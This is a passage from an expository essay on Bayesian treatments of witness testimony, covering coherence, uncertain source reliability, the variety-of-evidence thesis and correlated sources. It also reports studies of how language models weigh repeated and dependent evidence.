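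This theorem depends more than Bovens and Hartmann's on which factors are held equal. Olsson lets the prior vary because, on a measure such as Shogenji's, it is part of what makes agreement coherent. Huemer (2006), in his review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, argues that a factor can influence coherence and still need to be held fixed. If the prior is held fixed here, the two witnesses' claims can no longer differ in any way a measure could detect, and the theorem has nothing to apply to. A coherentist who accepts Huemer's argument can set Olsson's theorem aside, but still has to deal with the reversal between D and E.

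Both results also assume that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Huemer objects that a story gains coherence when several witnesses tell it independently, but not when one witness repeats it. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of "coherence". But the stories in each comparison above come from the same number of independent witnesses, so counting sources would not remove the reversals.

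### Testing a model with whole stories

The posterior, unlike the rule "believe the more coherent story", is therefore an exact target, provided the prompt gives the prior probability of each combination of true and false claims and the two error rates, and states that the reports are independent.

Coherence may still be a useful shortcut for people who can't calculate. Schubert and Olsson cite computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent stories were usually, though not always, more probable. They also cite experiments suggesting that jurors construct stories from the evidence and favour the one that is most coherent and covers the most evidence. If a language model has learned this shortcut from human writing, easy problems may not reveal it, because the shortcut often ranks their answers correctly.

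Stories whose ranking reverses when the witnesses' false-alarm rate changes are a better test. A and B differ by only two to four percentage points, but Bovens and Hartmann also give a pair of two-claim stories with wider gaps. In the first story, the prior probabilities of no, one and two false claims are 20%, 70% and 10%. In the second, they are 10%, 10% and 80%. If witnesses have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, the posterior probability that both claims are true is 74% for the first story and 85% for the second. If the false-alarm rate is 40%, the posteriors are 35% and 29%. A model that ranks stories only by how well their claims fit together, or only by the prior probability of the whole story, will rank the same story higher in both prompts.

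The Tokyo stories can still test whether a model ranks two probabilities correctly when the prompt doesn't give the witnesses' reliability. If the witnesses are equally reliable, better than randomisers and less than perfect, the body is more likely to be in the overlap, squares 51 to 60, after reports of squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61 than after reports of squares 41 to 60 and 51 to 70. A model that gives the overlap a lower probability in the first case is wrong, even though neither prompt has an exact target.

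## Witnesses whose reliability is uncertain

A source that is right 70% of the time says that a claim with a prior of 20% is true. This raises the probability to 37%. The source then checks again and gives the same answer. If the second report adds as much log-odds as the first, the probability rises to 58%. But both reports come from the same source, and "right 70% of the time" can describe very different sources:

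| What "70% reliable" means | One report | Two agreeing reports | Three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 70% chance of being right each time | 37% | 58% | 76% |
| Its reliability is unknown but averages 70%, with a Beta(7,3) distribution | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| It is a truth-teller (probability 0.4) or a fair randomiser | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| It always tells the truth (probability 0.7) or always lies | 37% | 37% | 37% |

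In the third row, the average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In the last row, the source was certain to repeat its first report, so its later reports add no evidence.

The general formula treats reliability as a second hidden quantity. Suppose the reports are independent once both the truth and the source's reliability r are fixed. Two "yes" reports then have probability r² if the claim is true and (1 − r)² if it is false. Since r is unknown, each must be averaged over its possible values. If r has mean m and variance v, the likelihood ratio is

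(m² + v) / ((1 − m)² + v)

For m = 0.7, this falls from 5.44 when v = 0 to 2.33 when v = 0.21, the largest variance possible with that mean. "70% reliable" therefore determines an exact target for one report but only a range for two, from 37% to 58%, which still rules out an answer of 70%.

### Truth-teller or randomiser

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, analyse a source that is a truth-teller with probability s and otherwise a randomiser, which says "yes" with probability a. A listener has to revise beliefs about the claim and the source at the same time.

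Suppose s = 0.5, a = 0.9 and the claim has a prior of 30%. Before the report there are four possibilities:

| | Prior probability | Chance of a "yes" | Probability after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, truth-teller | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| Claim true, randomiser | 15% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Claim false, truth-teller | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claim false, randomiser | 35% | 90% | 52.5% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the entries in the first two, divided by the sum of those products, 60%. The probability of the claim rises from 30% to 47.5%, but the probability that the source is a truth-teller falls from 50% to 25%. Someone can therefore consistently believe a claim more because of a report while trusting its source less.

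With p as the prior of the claim, the same calculation gives

likelihood ratio for the claim = 1 + s / ((1 − s)a)

probability of a truth-teller after a "yes" = sp / (sp + (1 − s)a)

Before anyone knows the truth, a truth-teller says "yes" with probability p, and a randomiser does so with probability a. A first "yes" therefore raises trust in the witness only if p > a. In the example, a "no" would have raised trust to 87.5%, because the randomiser there rarely says "no".

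Trust in a witness can recover if other witnesses agree. Suppose more witnesses of the same kind, with independent reliabilities, also say "yes". The probability of the claim rises to 66% after two witnesses and 80% after three, and trust in the first witness rises from 25% to 35% and then 42%. Trust returns to above 50% after six witnesses. It also rises if the first witness repeats the "yes", because a truth-teller is certain to repeat it, whereas a randomiser may not.

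### Learning from a track record

A source may also have a reliability anywhere between 0 and 1. The usual way to represent uncertainty about it is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

r^(α − 1) × (1 − r)^(β − 1)

A Beta(α, β) distribution can represent uncertainty about a witness's reliability r, the probability that a report from the witness is correct. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). Beta(1,1) treats every value of r as equally likely. Each correct report adds 1 to α and each wrong one adds 1 to β, so a witness who starts at Beta(1,1) and gives three correct reports and one wrong one has the distribution Beta(4,2), with a mean of 2/3.

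For k agreeing reports on a new claim, the likelihood ratio is the average of r^k divided by the average of (1 − r)^k. For a Beta distribution this simplifies to

[α(α + 1)…(α + k − 1)] / [β(β + 1)…(β + k − 1)]

Under Beta(4,2), the ratio is 4/2 = 2 after one report, (4 × 5)/(2 × 3) = 3.33 after two and (4 × 5 × 6)/(2 × 3 × 4) = 5 after three. If the source were known to have r = 2/3, the ratios would be 2, 4 and 8. After ten agreeing reports, the ratio is 26 under Beta(4,2) and 1,024 under the known r.

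The second report is weaker evidence than the first because the first is also evidence about the source's reliability. If the claim is true, the first "yes" was correct, so the record becomes Beta(5,2) and the probability of another correct report is 5/7. If the claim is false, the first "yes" was wrong, so the record becomes Beta(4,3) and the probability of another mistake is 3/7 instead of 1/3. The second "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5/3 instead of 2.

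A track record alone doesn't determine an exact target. If every reliability was equally likely beforehand, three correct reports and one wrong one give a likelihood ratio of 2 for the next report. Someone who expected most sources to be good and started from Beta(8,2) would have Beta(11,3) and a ratio of 3.67. The starting distribution matters much less for a single new report if the record is long. With 300 correct reports and 100 wrong ones, the two ratios are 2.98 and 3.02. A prompt with a short record must therefore include how reliable such sources tend to be. The same applies when a test combines track records with relayed reports, as one recent benchmark does.

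### When a source contradicts itself

If the source in the opening example says "yes" and then "no", the target stays at the 20% prior for each of the first three kinds of source. A source that is equally accurate about true and false claims is as likely to be right and then wrong as to be wrong and then right, so the two reports cancel whatever its reliability. An experimenter can therefore use a contradictory pair to set an exact target even when the prompt gives no distribution for r, provided the prompt says that the source is equally accurate about true and false claims. A source that always tells the truth or always lies could not contradict itself on the same question.

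The models give different answers again after three reports. If a source with a known reliability of 70% says "yes", "no", "yes", the probability of the claim is 37%, since only the margin of "yes" over "no" counts. If the reliability instead has a Beta(7,3) distribution, the probability is 33%. If the source is either a truth-teller or a fair randomiser, it is 20%, because the contradiction proves that the source is a randomiser and makes all three reports worthless. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, use the same sequence to contrast Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Olsson, in which reliability can take any value from 0 to 1, usually with a Beta distribution.

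With a Beta distribution, even an unlimited supply of reports may not settle the claim. Suppose a source with the record Beta(4,2) answers the same question repeatedly and says "yes" 70% of the time. With an even prior, the claim has a probability of 75% after ten reports, 83% after a hundred and 84% after a thousand, and it never rises above 84.5%. The source could be right 70% of the time about a true claim or wrong 70% of the time about a false one, and only the initial distribution makes one of these more likely than the other.

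### Revising trust one report at a time

Merdes and colleagues point out that we lose information if we carry forward only the updated probabilities of the claim and of the source's reliability after each report. The first report makes the two dependent on each other, and separate probabilities don't record that dependence.

The error is easiest to see with a source that either always tells the truth (probability 0.7) or always lies. After its first "yes", the claim is true exactly when the source is truthful, so the claim and the source's truthfulness each have a probability of 37%. A second "yes" should change nothing. But someone who remembers only those two probabilities will treat it as a new report from a source that is probably a liar, and lower the claim's probability from 37% to 25%.

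The shortcut also makes the order of the reports matter. For the source that is a truth-teller with probability 0.4 and otherwise a fair randomiser, "yes" followed by "no" gives 28%, while "no" followed by "yes" gives 25%. The correct answer is 20% in both orders. A test that replaces the earlier reports with a language model's own earlier probabilities can therefore remove information the model needs to answer correctly.

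Merdes and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much this kind of updating helps when nobody reveals which reports were correct. Each simulated listener received ten reports from one source. Merdes and colleagues varied the source's true reliability and the proportion of true claims from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, ran each combination 1,000 times, and gave the final belief a Brier score. One listener used a report-by-report version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and another used Olsson's. A third always assumed that the source was right about two thirds of the time.

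When the listeners started with an even prior for the claim, revising trust made almost no difference to their accuracy. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong, although Olsson's model can represent one. A consistent liar produces the same stream of agreeing reports as a consistent truth-teller, so a listener who begins with some trust will trust the liar more and more. Knowing how often such claims are true helped the listeners judge the source, especially when nearly all or nearly none were true, but the gains in accuracy were limited.

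Merdes and colleagues also criticise the exact calculation, in which the listener considers all the reports together. They argue that it doesn't learn a source's reliability, because the result depends only on the distribution assumed at the start. The example of the source that says "yes" 70% of the time partly supports this, because the initial distribution never stops affecting the result. But the exact calculation does adjust the weight of later reports. For the truth-teller or fair randomiser, the first "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 and the second has a ratio of 1.57.

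### One report each from separate sources

These complications disappear when each source makes a single report and the sources' reliabilities are independent. The probability that two sources both say "yes" about a true claim is then the product of the two sources' average values of r. No squares appear, so the variance doesn't matter. In the opening example, one report each from two such sources gives 58% for every kind of source in the table.

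The statement "each source is right 70% of the time" is therefore enough to give an exact target here, if the prompt also states that the two sources' reliabilities are independent. If instead two experts trained at the same school, and this makes them either both truth-tellers or both fair randomisers, their two reports provide exactly as much evidence as two reports from one such source, and the answer is 48%.

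If the randomiser isn't fair, the prompt must supply both the average hit rate and the average false-alarm rate, or the values of s and a from which to calculate them. For example, if s = a = 0.2, the average hit rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 and the average false-alarm rate is 0.16.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Many scientists and philosophers accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. A report from a new source should then add more support than a repeated report from the same source. This is true in the opening example unless r is known to be 70%, in which case both add the same support.

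Bovens and Hartmann show that the thesis can fail. In their model, the likelihood ratios for two "yes" reports are

one source twice: 1 + s / ((1 − s)a²)

two independent sources: (1 + s / ((1 − s)a))²

If s = a = 0.2, one source reporting twice gives a likelihood ratio of 7.25, and two sources reporting once each give 5.06. These raise an even prior to 88% and 84%. One source supports the claim more strongly than two whenever (1 − a)(1 − s) > 1/2. This requires both s and a to be below 1/2, so it never happens with a fair randomiser.

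Randomisers of this kind seldom say "yes", and they rarely say it twice. With an even prior on the hypothesis, two "yes" reports from the same source raise the probability that it is a truth-teller from 20% to 76%. If the second "yes" comes from another source, the probability that the first is a truth-teller rises only to 46%. When trust starts low, the extra trust gained from a repeated report can outweigh the benefit of having independent sources.

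More strangely, a second report in favor of a hypothesis can make it less probable. Suppose a hypothesis makes two predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, independently of the other. The instrument that reports on both is a truth-teller with probability 0.5 and otherwise says "yes" 90% of the time. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, a "yes" on one prediction raises it to 55%, but a "yes" on the other then lowers it to 52%. Two improbable predictions have apparently come true, and the better explanation is that the instrument says "yes" to almost anything. The probability that it is a truth-teller falls from 50% to 18% after the first "yes" and to 6% after the second.

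*The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) recounts Claveau's 2013 objection that unreliable instruments are more often biased than random. In Claveau's model, an unreliable source always reports "yes" or always reports "no". Every source, reliable or not, therefore repeats its first report, so measuring again with the same source adds no evidence. If 20% of sources are reliable and 20% of the unreliable ones always report "yes", a "yes" from one source gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25 however often it is repeated, while a "yes" from each of two sources gives 5.06. The variety of evidence thesis holds in every such case.

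Osimani and Landes changed the model again so that reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards "yes", as a study might if its sponsor wants a certain result. In this model the thesis can fail.

Claveau had also argued that independence comes in degrees, since two instruments may share a component and two witnesses may be related. He found cases in which making two sources slightly more independent weakened their joint support, even though fully independent sources always did better than a single one. Landes replies that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent because it can produce negative probabilities. The measure sets the probability that both sources are reliable to ρ^(1 + δ), where ρ is the probability that one is reliable and δ runs from 0 for full dependence to 1 for full independence. It applies the same formula to sources that always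 say "yes" and to sources that always say "no". If 69% of sources are reliable, 1% always say "yes" and 30% always say "no", then at δ = 0.1 the probability that the first source is reliable while the second always says "yes" is about −0.3%. Claveau's counterexamples disappear under a simpler measure that Landes proposes.

Landes's reply removes the problem of degrees, but Bovens and Hartmann's original cases still hold. The thesis is a good rule for sources with lasting biases but can fail for sources whose errors are independent from one report to the next. People who repeat a story are usually closer to Claveau's model, because someone who misread a number plate will keep reporting the same wrong number. A test prompt with repeated reports should therefore state whether the source makes a new observation each time.

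### Agreement on improbable claims

The philosopher L. J. Cohen, whose case of the two unreliable witnesses came up earlier, also wrote about agreement between witnesses. Olsson attributed to him the view that when two witnesses agree, the less probable their claim was beforehand, the more confident we may be that it is true, and criticised this view in 2002.

The truth-teller-or-randomiser model shows when it is correct. As in the police line-up described earlier, let a equal the prior p of the claim. With u = s/(1 − s), the odds that a witness is a truth-teller, two independent witnesses who agree give

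posterior odds = (p + u)² / (p(1 − p))

| Prior of the claim | Posterior if s = 10% | Posterior if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 33% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

When two witnesses name the same suspect, lowering the prior p first lowers the posterior and then raises it. The turning point is p = s/(1 + s), where s is the probability that each witness is reliable. This is 9% for s = 10% and 33% for s = 50%. Below the turning point, a lower prior gives a higher posterior, because two witnesses who name suspects at random are very unlikely to pick the same one out of a thousand. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

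The effect depends on *a* decreasing as *p* decreases. On a yes-or-no question where randomisers say "yes" half the time, the likelihood ratio is the same for every claim, so the claim that was less probable before the testimony is still less probable after it.

Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder replied to Olsson in the same year. They doubted that Cohen had meant anything so strong, but argued there was more truth in the view than Olsson allowed. They also objected that Olsson's witnesses were not independent in the standard sense, while Cohen had written about independent ones. Independence can affect which of two claims ends up more probable. With s = 10% and independent witnesses, a claim with a prior of 10% stays less probable than one with a prior of 30%. If the two witnesses are instead either both truth-tellers or both randomisers, the first claim becomes more probable than the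 second, at 57% against 49%.

A second dispute was about corroboration, meaning how strongly witnesses' agreement supports a claim rather than how probable it makes the claim. The four argued that Olsson's criticism relied on one measure of corroboration and failed on others. In a further reply, Olsson accepted several of their improvements to the model but rejected their defence of Cohen.

### How people revise their trust

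In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested whether people's trust falls and then recovers as Bovens and Hartmann's model implies. In each of two experiments, 100 people read about a possible stock market crash in the next six months and about possible growth in Norway's salmon population. They first rated how likely each event was and how reliable economists and biologists are. Three experts then said, one after another, that they were completely certain the event would happen. After each statement, participants again rated how likely the event was, and they rated the reliability of every expert who had spoken.

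In the first experiment, participants gave the crash an average probability of 32%, although the text put the historical rate at 5%. They rated economists' reliability at 60%. After one economist predicted a crash, participants thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first one rose again. Madsen and colleagues' Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect, were about 10,900 for the fall in trust and over 100 billion for the recovery. The second experiment replicated both findings. For the salmon, whose growth people already thought about 80% likely, trust in the biologists rose only slightly.

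Participants then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school. In the first experiment, the school had either a very good or a very bad reputation. A bad reputation lowered belief in both events, while a good one lowered belief only in the crash. In the second experiment, participants didn't know whether the school was good or bad. Belief in a crash still fell among those told that the economists had attended the same school, but not among those told that they had attended different ones.

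This fall in belief is in the right direction if unreliable experts are fair randomisers, as Madsen and colleagues assume, and people begin with a trust of around 60%, but it isn't right in general. When s = a = 0.2, discovering that two agreeing sources share their reliability should raise belief.

The experiments support the model's predictions about the direction of people's revisions but not about their size. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch's *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), an earlier study of 100 people with the same two stories, reports enough averages for a rough check. On average, participants began with a 29% probability for the crash and 64% trust in economists, and after three predictions they put the probability of the crash at 65%. From the same starting points, Bovens and Hartmann's model with independent experts gives about 90% or more, whatever the value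 of a.

People may still have been reasoning well. The questions defined reliability as having relevant information and being willing to share one's true beliefs, and an economist can meet both conditions and still be wrong about a crash. Participants may also have suspected from the start that economists share their sources. The experiment therefore has no exact correct answer to compare responses with. Also, averages over people with different starting beliefs show only roughly how each person revised theirs.

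### Do language models keep track of the amount of evidence?

Three correct reports out of four and 300 out of 400 give nearly the same estimate of a witness's reliability, but a few new mistakes should change the first estimate much more than the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction, using coin tosses, which require the same calculation as a track record. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next toss is heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

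Researchers gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either the full sequence of up to 64 tosses or only the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, of which 25% or 75% were heads. By comparing how much the old and new proportions of heads influenced the final estimate, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model. For a correct reasoner, 64 old tosses have four times the influence of 16 new ones, so they are worth 64 new tosses in either format.

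The table gives the results for five of the models and two ways of asking the question.

| Model | Heads expected in 100 tosses: sequence | Heads expected in 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads on the next toss: sequence | Chance of heads on the next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
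| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were presented as a sequence, and of 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. Both questions have the same correct answer, but switching between them could more than double the weight a model gave to the same evidence.

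A model's current estimate doesn't reveal this error. For six models they ran on their own machines, Li and colleagues selected sequences and summaries that led to estimates within 0.02 of each other. After the same sixteen new tosses, the estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models. In four, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the sequence, while in Qwen3.8-27B the estimate from the sequence moved 2.5 times as far.

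The error largely disappeared when models reasoned in writing. Three of the Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as a sequence or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Li and colleagues conclude that without such reasoning, models keep no count of their evidence and re-estimate its weight from the text each time. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated the 64 tosses as worth about 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of a sequence.

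Some of the study's prompts replaced tosses with a source's statement of the probability of heads, and said that the source's earlier reports "were judged accurate" 95% or 55% of the time. When asked for the expected number of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the stated probability after sixteen new tosses. The other five models did, giving the statement the weight of 11 to 288 tosses. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the statement for the source's reliability and abandoned it when the tosses contradicted it. These prompts don't determine an exact correct answer, because they don't specify what an inaccurate source would say or how close a stated probability must be to count as accurate.

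The tosses have exact targets, but errors in weighing them might have little effect on a witness problem. Suppose a long record puts a source's average reliability at 70%, and the source makes two agreeing reports on a claim with a prior of 20%. A model that treats the record as 64 observations should answer 57%, and one that treats it as 9 should answer 54%. A more sensitive test would use two prompts that differ only in the kind of source. In the first, the source has a known reliability of 70%. In the second, it is either a truth-teller or a fair randomiser, with an average reliability of 70%. The target for both prompts is 37% after one report, but after two it is 58% for the first and 48% for the second. A model that works only from the average will answer 58% to both after two reports.

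## Dependent witnesses when the dependence is stated

Four people each write that a gate was open. Two are clerks who looked at the same photograph of the gate. A shadow may have made that photograph misleading, and either clerk may have misread it. The third person is a colleague who copied the first clerk's note without looking at any photograph, and the fourth, in another office, described a photograph from a different camera.

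Suppose that the gate was as likely to be open as shut, and that any single note is right 65% of the time. The first clerk's note raises the probability of "open" to 65%. The value of one more note depends on how its writer arrived at it:

| Additional note | Likelihood ratio of both notes | Probability of "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the first | 1.86 | 65% |
| From the same photograph, with a correlation of 0.3 between the clerks' errors | 2.57 | 72% |
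| From an independent photograph | 3.45 | 78% |

A copy would match the first note whether the gate was open or shut, so it adds no evidence. The other clerk's note makes a misreading less likely but doesn't help if the photograph itself is misleading. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) draws the same distinctions for AI agents that read shared documents. Treating all the reports as independent makes a system overconfident, but treating every report from one document as a copy discards evidence.

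The 72% is an exact target only because the table gives the correlation. Shao and colleagues also give the tested model the correlation, and they vary it while keeping the reliability of a single report at 65%.

### Two sources with three reports each

In their witness model, each of two sources has its own reading of a hidden yes-or-no fact, as each photograph does. The reading is right with probability a. Each source then makes three reports, and each report misstates the reading with probability e, independently of the others. A report is correct if the reading is right and the report states it correctly, or if the reading is wrong and the report misstates it:

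r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The dependence δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. Without any correlation, both reports would be correct with probability r². The correlation adds δr(1 − r), so

a(1 − e)² + (1 − a)e² = r² + δr(1 − r)

Solving the two equations gives e(1 − e) = (1 − δ)r(1 − r) and a = (r − e)/(1 − 2e). For r = 0.65:

| Dependence δ | Reading is right (a) | Report misstates the reading (e) |
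|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% |

Raising δ shifts the source of error from the clerks to the photograph. At δ = 0 the photograph is always right and each clerk errs independently, so the three reports are independent even though they share a source. At δ = 1 the clerks never misread the photograph, so all three reports are right if it is right and wrong if it is wrong.

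This is uncertain reliability in another form. If δ = 0.3, a source's reports are right 80% of the time when its reading is right and 20% of the time when its reading is wrong. The listener doesn't know which kind of source this is, so the formula for two agreeing reports from a source of uncertain reliability applies, with a variance of δr(1 − r).

### One posterior, step by step

A sample prompt by Shao and colleagues has an even prior and δ = 0.3. Source F reports "yes" three times, and source B reports "yes", "no" and "yes".

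If the truth is "yes", source F gives three "yes" reports either because its reading is right and every report states it correctly, or because its reading is wrong and every report misstates it:

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If the truth is "no", the two probabilities for the reading change places:

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio for source F is 0.387/0.135 = 2.87. For source B, the "no" cancels one "yes", as contradictory reports from an equally accurate source always do. This leaves the weight of a single report, 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, at every level of dependence δ below 1; at δ = 1, a source can't contradict itself. The two sources are independent, so their ratios multiply to 5.33, and the exact target is 84%.

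Someone who treated all six reports as independent would answer 92%. Someone who counted only the first report from each source would answer 78%.

On the log-odds scale, source F's three reports are worth log 2.87 / log 1.86 = 1.70 independent reports. The same calculation at the other levels gives:

| Dependence δ | Second agreeing report adds | Third adds | All three are worth | Gaussian discount |
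|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The Gaussian discount

The last column comes from an older correction for sources that give numerical estimates, such as several surveyors measuring a field. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, paid special attention to estimates with normally distributed errors. Suppose that m estimates have the same error variance v and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

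v(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

An average of k independent estimates would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal shows that the m estimates are worth

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ = 0.3, three estimates are worth 1.875, and even an unlimited number is worth only 1/ρ = 3.33. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

The discount is wrong for yes-or-no reports because it shrinks them all by the same factor, regardless of their content. At δ = 0.3, where the factor is 0.625, it counts source B's two-to-one split as 0.625 of a report instead of a full one, and source F's agreement as 1.875 reports instead of 1.702. In the sample problem the two errors partly cancel, and the discount gives 82% instead of 84%.

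The gap widens with more reports. Any number of agreeing "yes" reports can establish only that the source's reading is "yes". At δ = 0.3 that reading is right 74.9% of the time, so it is worth 1.77 independent reports. In the Gaussian case, more estimates from one source reveal its reading as an exact number, which is worth up to 3.33 single estimates. The discount is therefore exact for measurements with equally correlated normal errors, but only approximate for yes-or-no testimony.

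Bara tested the Gaussian version with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo contained its own error, and the model sometimes miscalculated the total. Bara combined repeated readings of one memo as if they were independent. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, intervals calculated the same way contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

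Much of the dependence came from the model, which tended to make the same mistake each time it read a memo. The correlation between its reading errors was 0.72. Given Bara's estimates, 32 readings of one memo would be worth 2.8 independent readings if its errors were independent, but with the measured correlation they are worth only 1.2.

### Six models on 2,976 problems

Shao and colleagues generated 744 problems at each of the four levels of dependence, with priors of 25%, 50% or 75%. They gave the problems to four closed models and two open ones, and first asked for a probability without advice on how to combine the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact target in 2,974 of the 2,976 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,114.

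The next table gives the weight that each model put on three agreeing reports from one source, in units of one independent report.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
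| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.06 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.54 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 5.51 |

Haiku and the two open models gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At δ = 1 the second and third reports add nothing, yet Haiku treated the three almost as if they were independent, and Gemma gave them the weight of more than five independent reports. Luna mostly stayed near the prior. In a subset of 998 problems, the prior was the right answer in 276, because the reports cancelled out, but Luna gave the prior in 541.

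These weights come from fitting a line to each model's answers. The fit is almost perfect for Opus and Sol and rough for the other four. Averaging across models can hide individual models' errors. At δ = 0.3, the mean weight of the four closed models is 1.68, close to the correct 1.70, because Haiku's overcounting offsets Luna's undercounting.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell a copy from a new report. In 240 of the problems, they replaced one source's third report with a verbatim copy or a rewording of its second, and used an identification number to mark it as a repeat. Opus and Sol gave new reports the correct extra weight and treated copies and rewordings alike. Haiku gave new reports 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct extra weight.

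The differences between models partly reflect how much they calculated. Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning before answering. Haiku's reasoning mode was off, though it could write out some working, and Luna wrote little beyond its answer. In a later run on the 998 problems, Shao and colleagues told the closed models not to show any working. Haiku's exact answers dropped from 375 to 75, while Sol, which could still use hidden reasoning, gave exact answers in all but one of its valid responses. Haiku's errors in the main test may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with its reasoning mode on.

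### Telling models to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues added an instruction that, for each source, the model should "use only its earliest original report and count it once" and treat that report as correct with probability r. All six reports stayed in the prompt.

We can calculate, before running a model, how far such a rule will miss the target. The table gives the average mismatch (squared distance from the exact target) for three rules.

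| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Counting only each source's earliest report is exact when the later reports just repeat it. The rule is worst at δ = 0, where it discards four of six independent reports. If all six say "yes" and the prior is even, the right answer is 98%, but the rule gives 78%. When a source's reports disagree, the result also depends on their order. If source B's "no" had arrived first in the sample problem, the rule would have counted one "yes" and one "no" and returned 50%, although the evidence and the target of 84% would be the same.

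Using the majority of each source's reports avoids this and cuts the average mismatch at δ = 0 by more than half. Most of the mismatch there comes from picking the earliest report rather than from counting each source once. Shao and colleagues haven't yet tested an instruction to use the majority.

Here is each model's mismatch without and with the instruction to count the earliest report. Sol's figures are within 0.0001 of those for Opus.

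| Model | No dependence (δ = 0) | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | Complete dependence (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 → 0.0441 | 0.0001 → 0.0230 | 0.0000 → 0.0123 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 → 0.0434 | 0.0185 → 0.0251 | 0.0221 → 0.0126 | 0.0312 → 0.0010 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 → 0.0648 | 0.0473 → 0.0451 | 0.0426 → 0.0379 | 0.0293 → 0.0263 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0358 → 0.0328 | 0.0284 → 0.0237 | 0.0485 → 0.0186 | 0.0967 → 0.0189 |
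| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0246 → 0.0501 | 0.0290 → 0.0298 | 0.0420 → 0.0294 | 0.0840 → 0.0411 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 2,976 problems. Their answers had been almost perfect before, so following a less accurate rule could only add that rule's error. At δ = 0, a mismatch of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points. This error comes from the instruction, because a model told to ignore four reports applies the rule correctly when it ignores them, even though the resulting posterior is poor.

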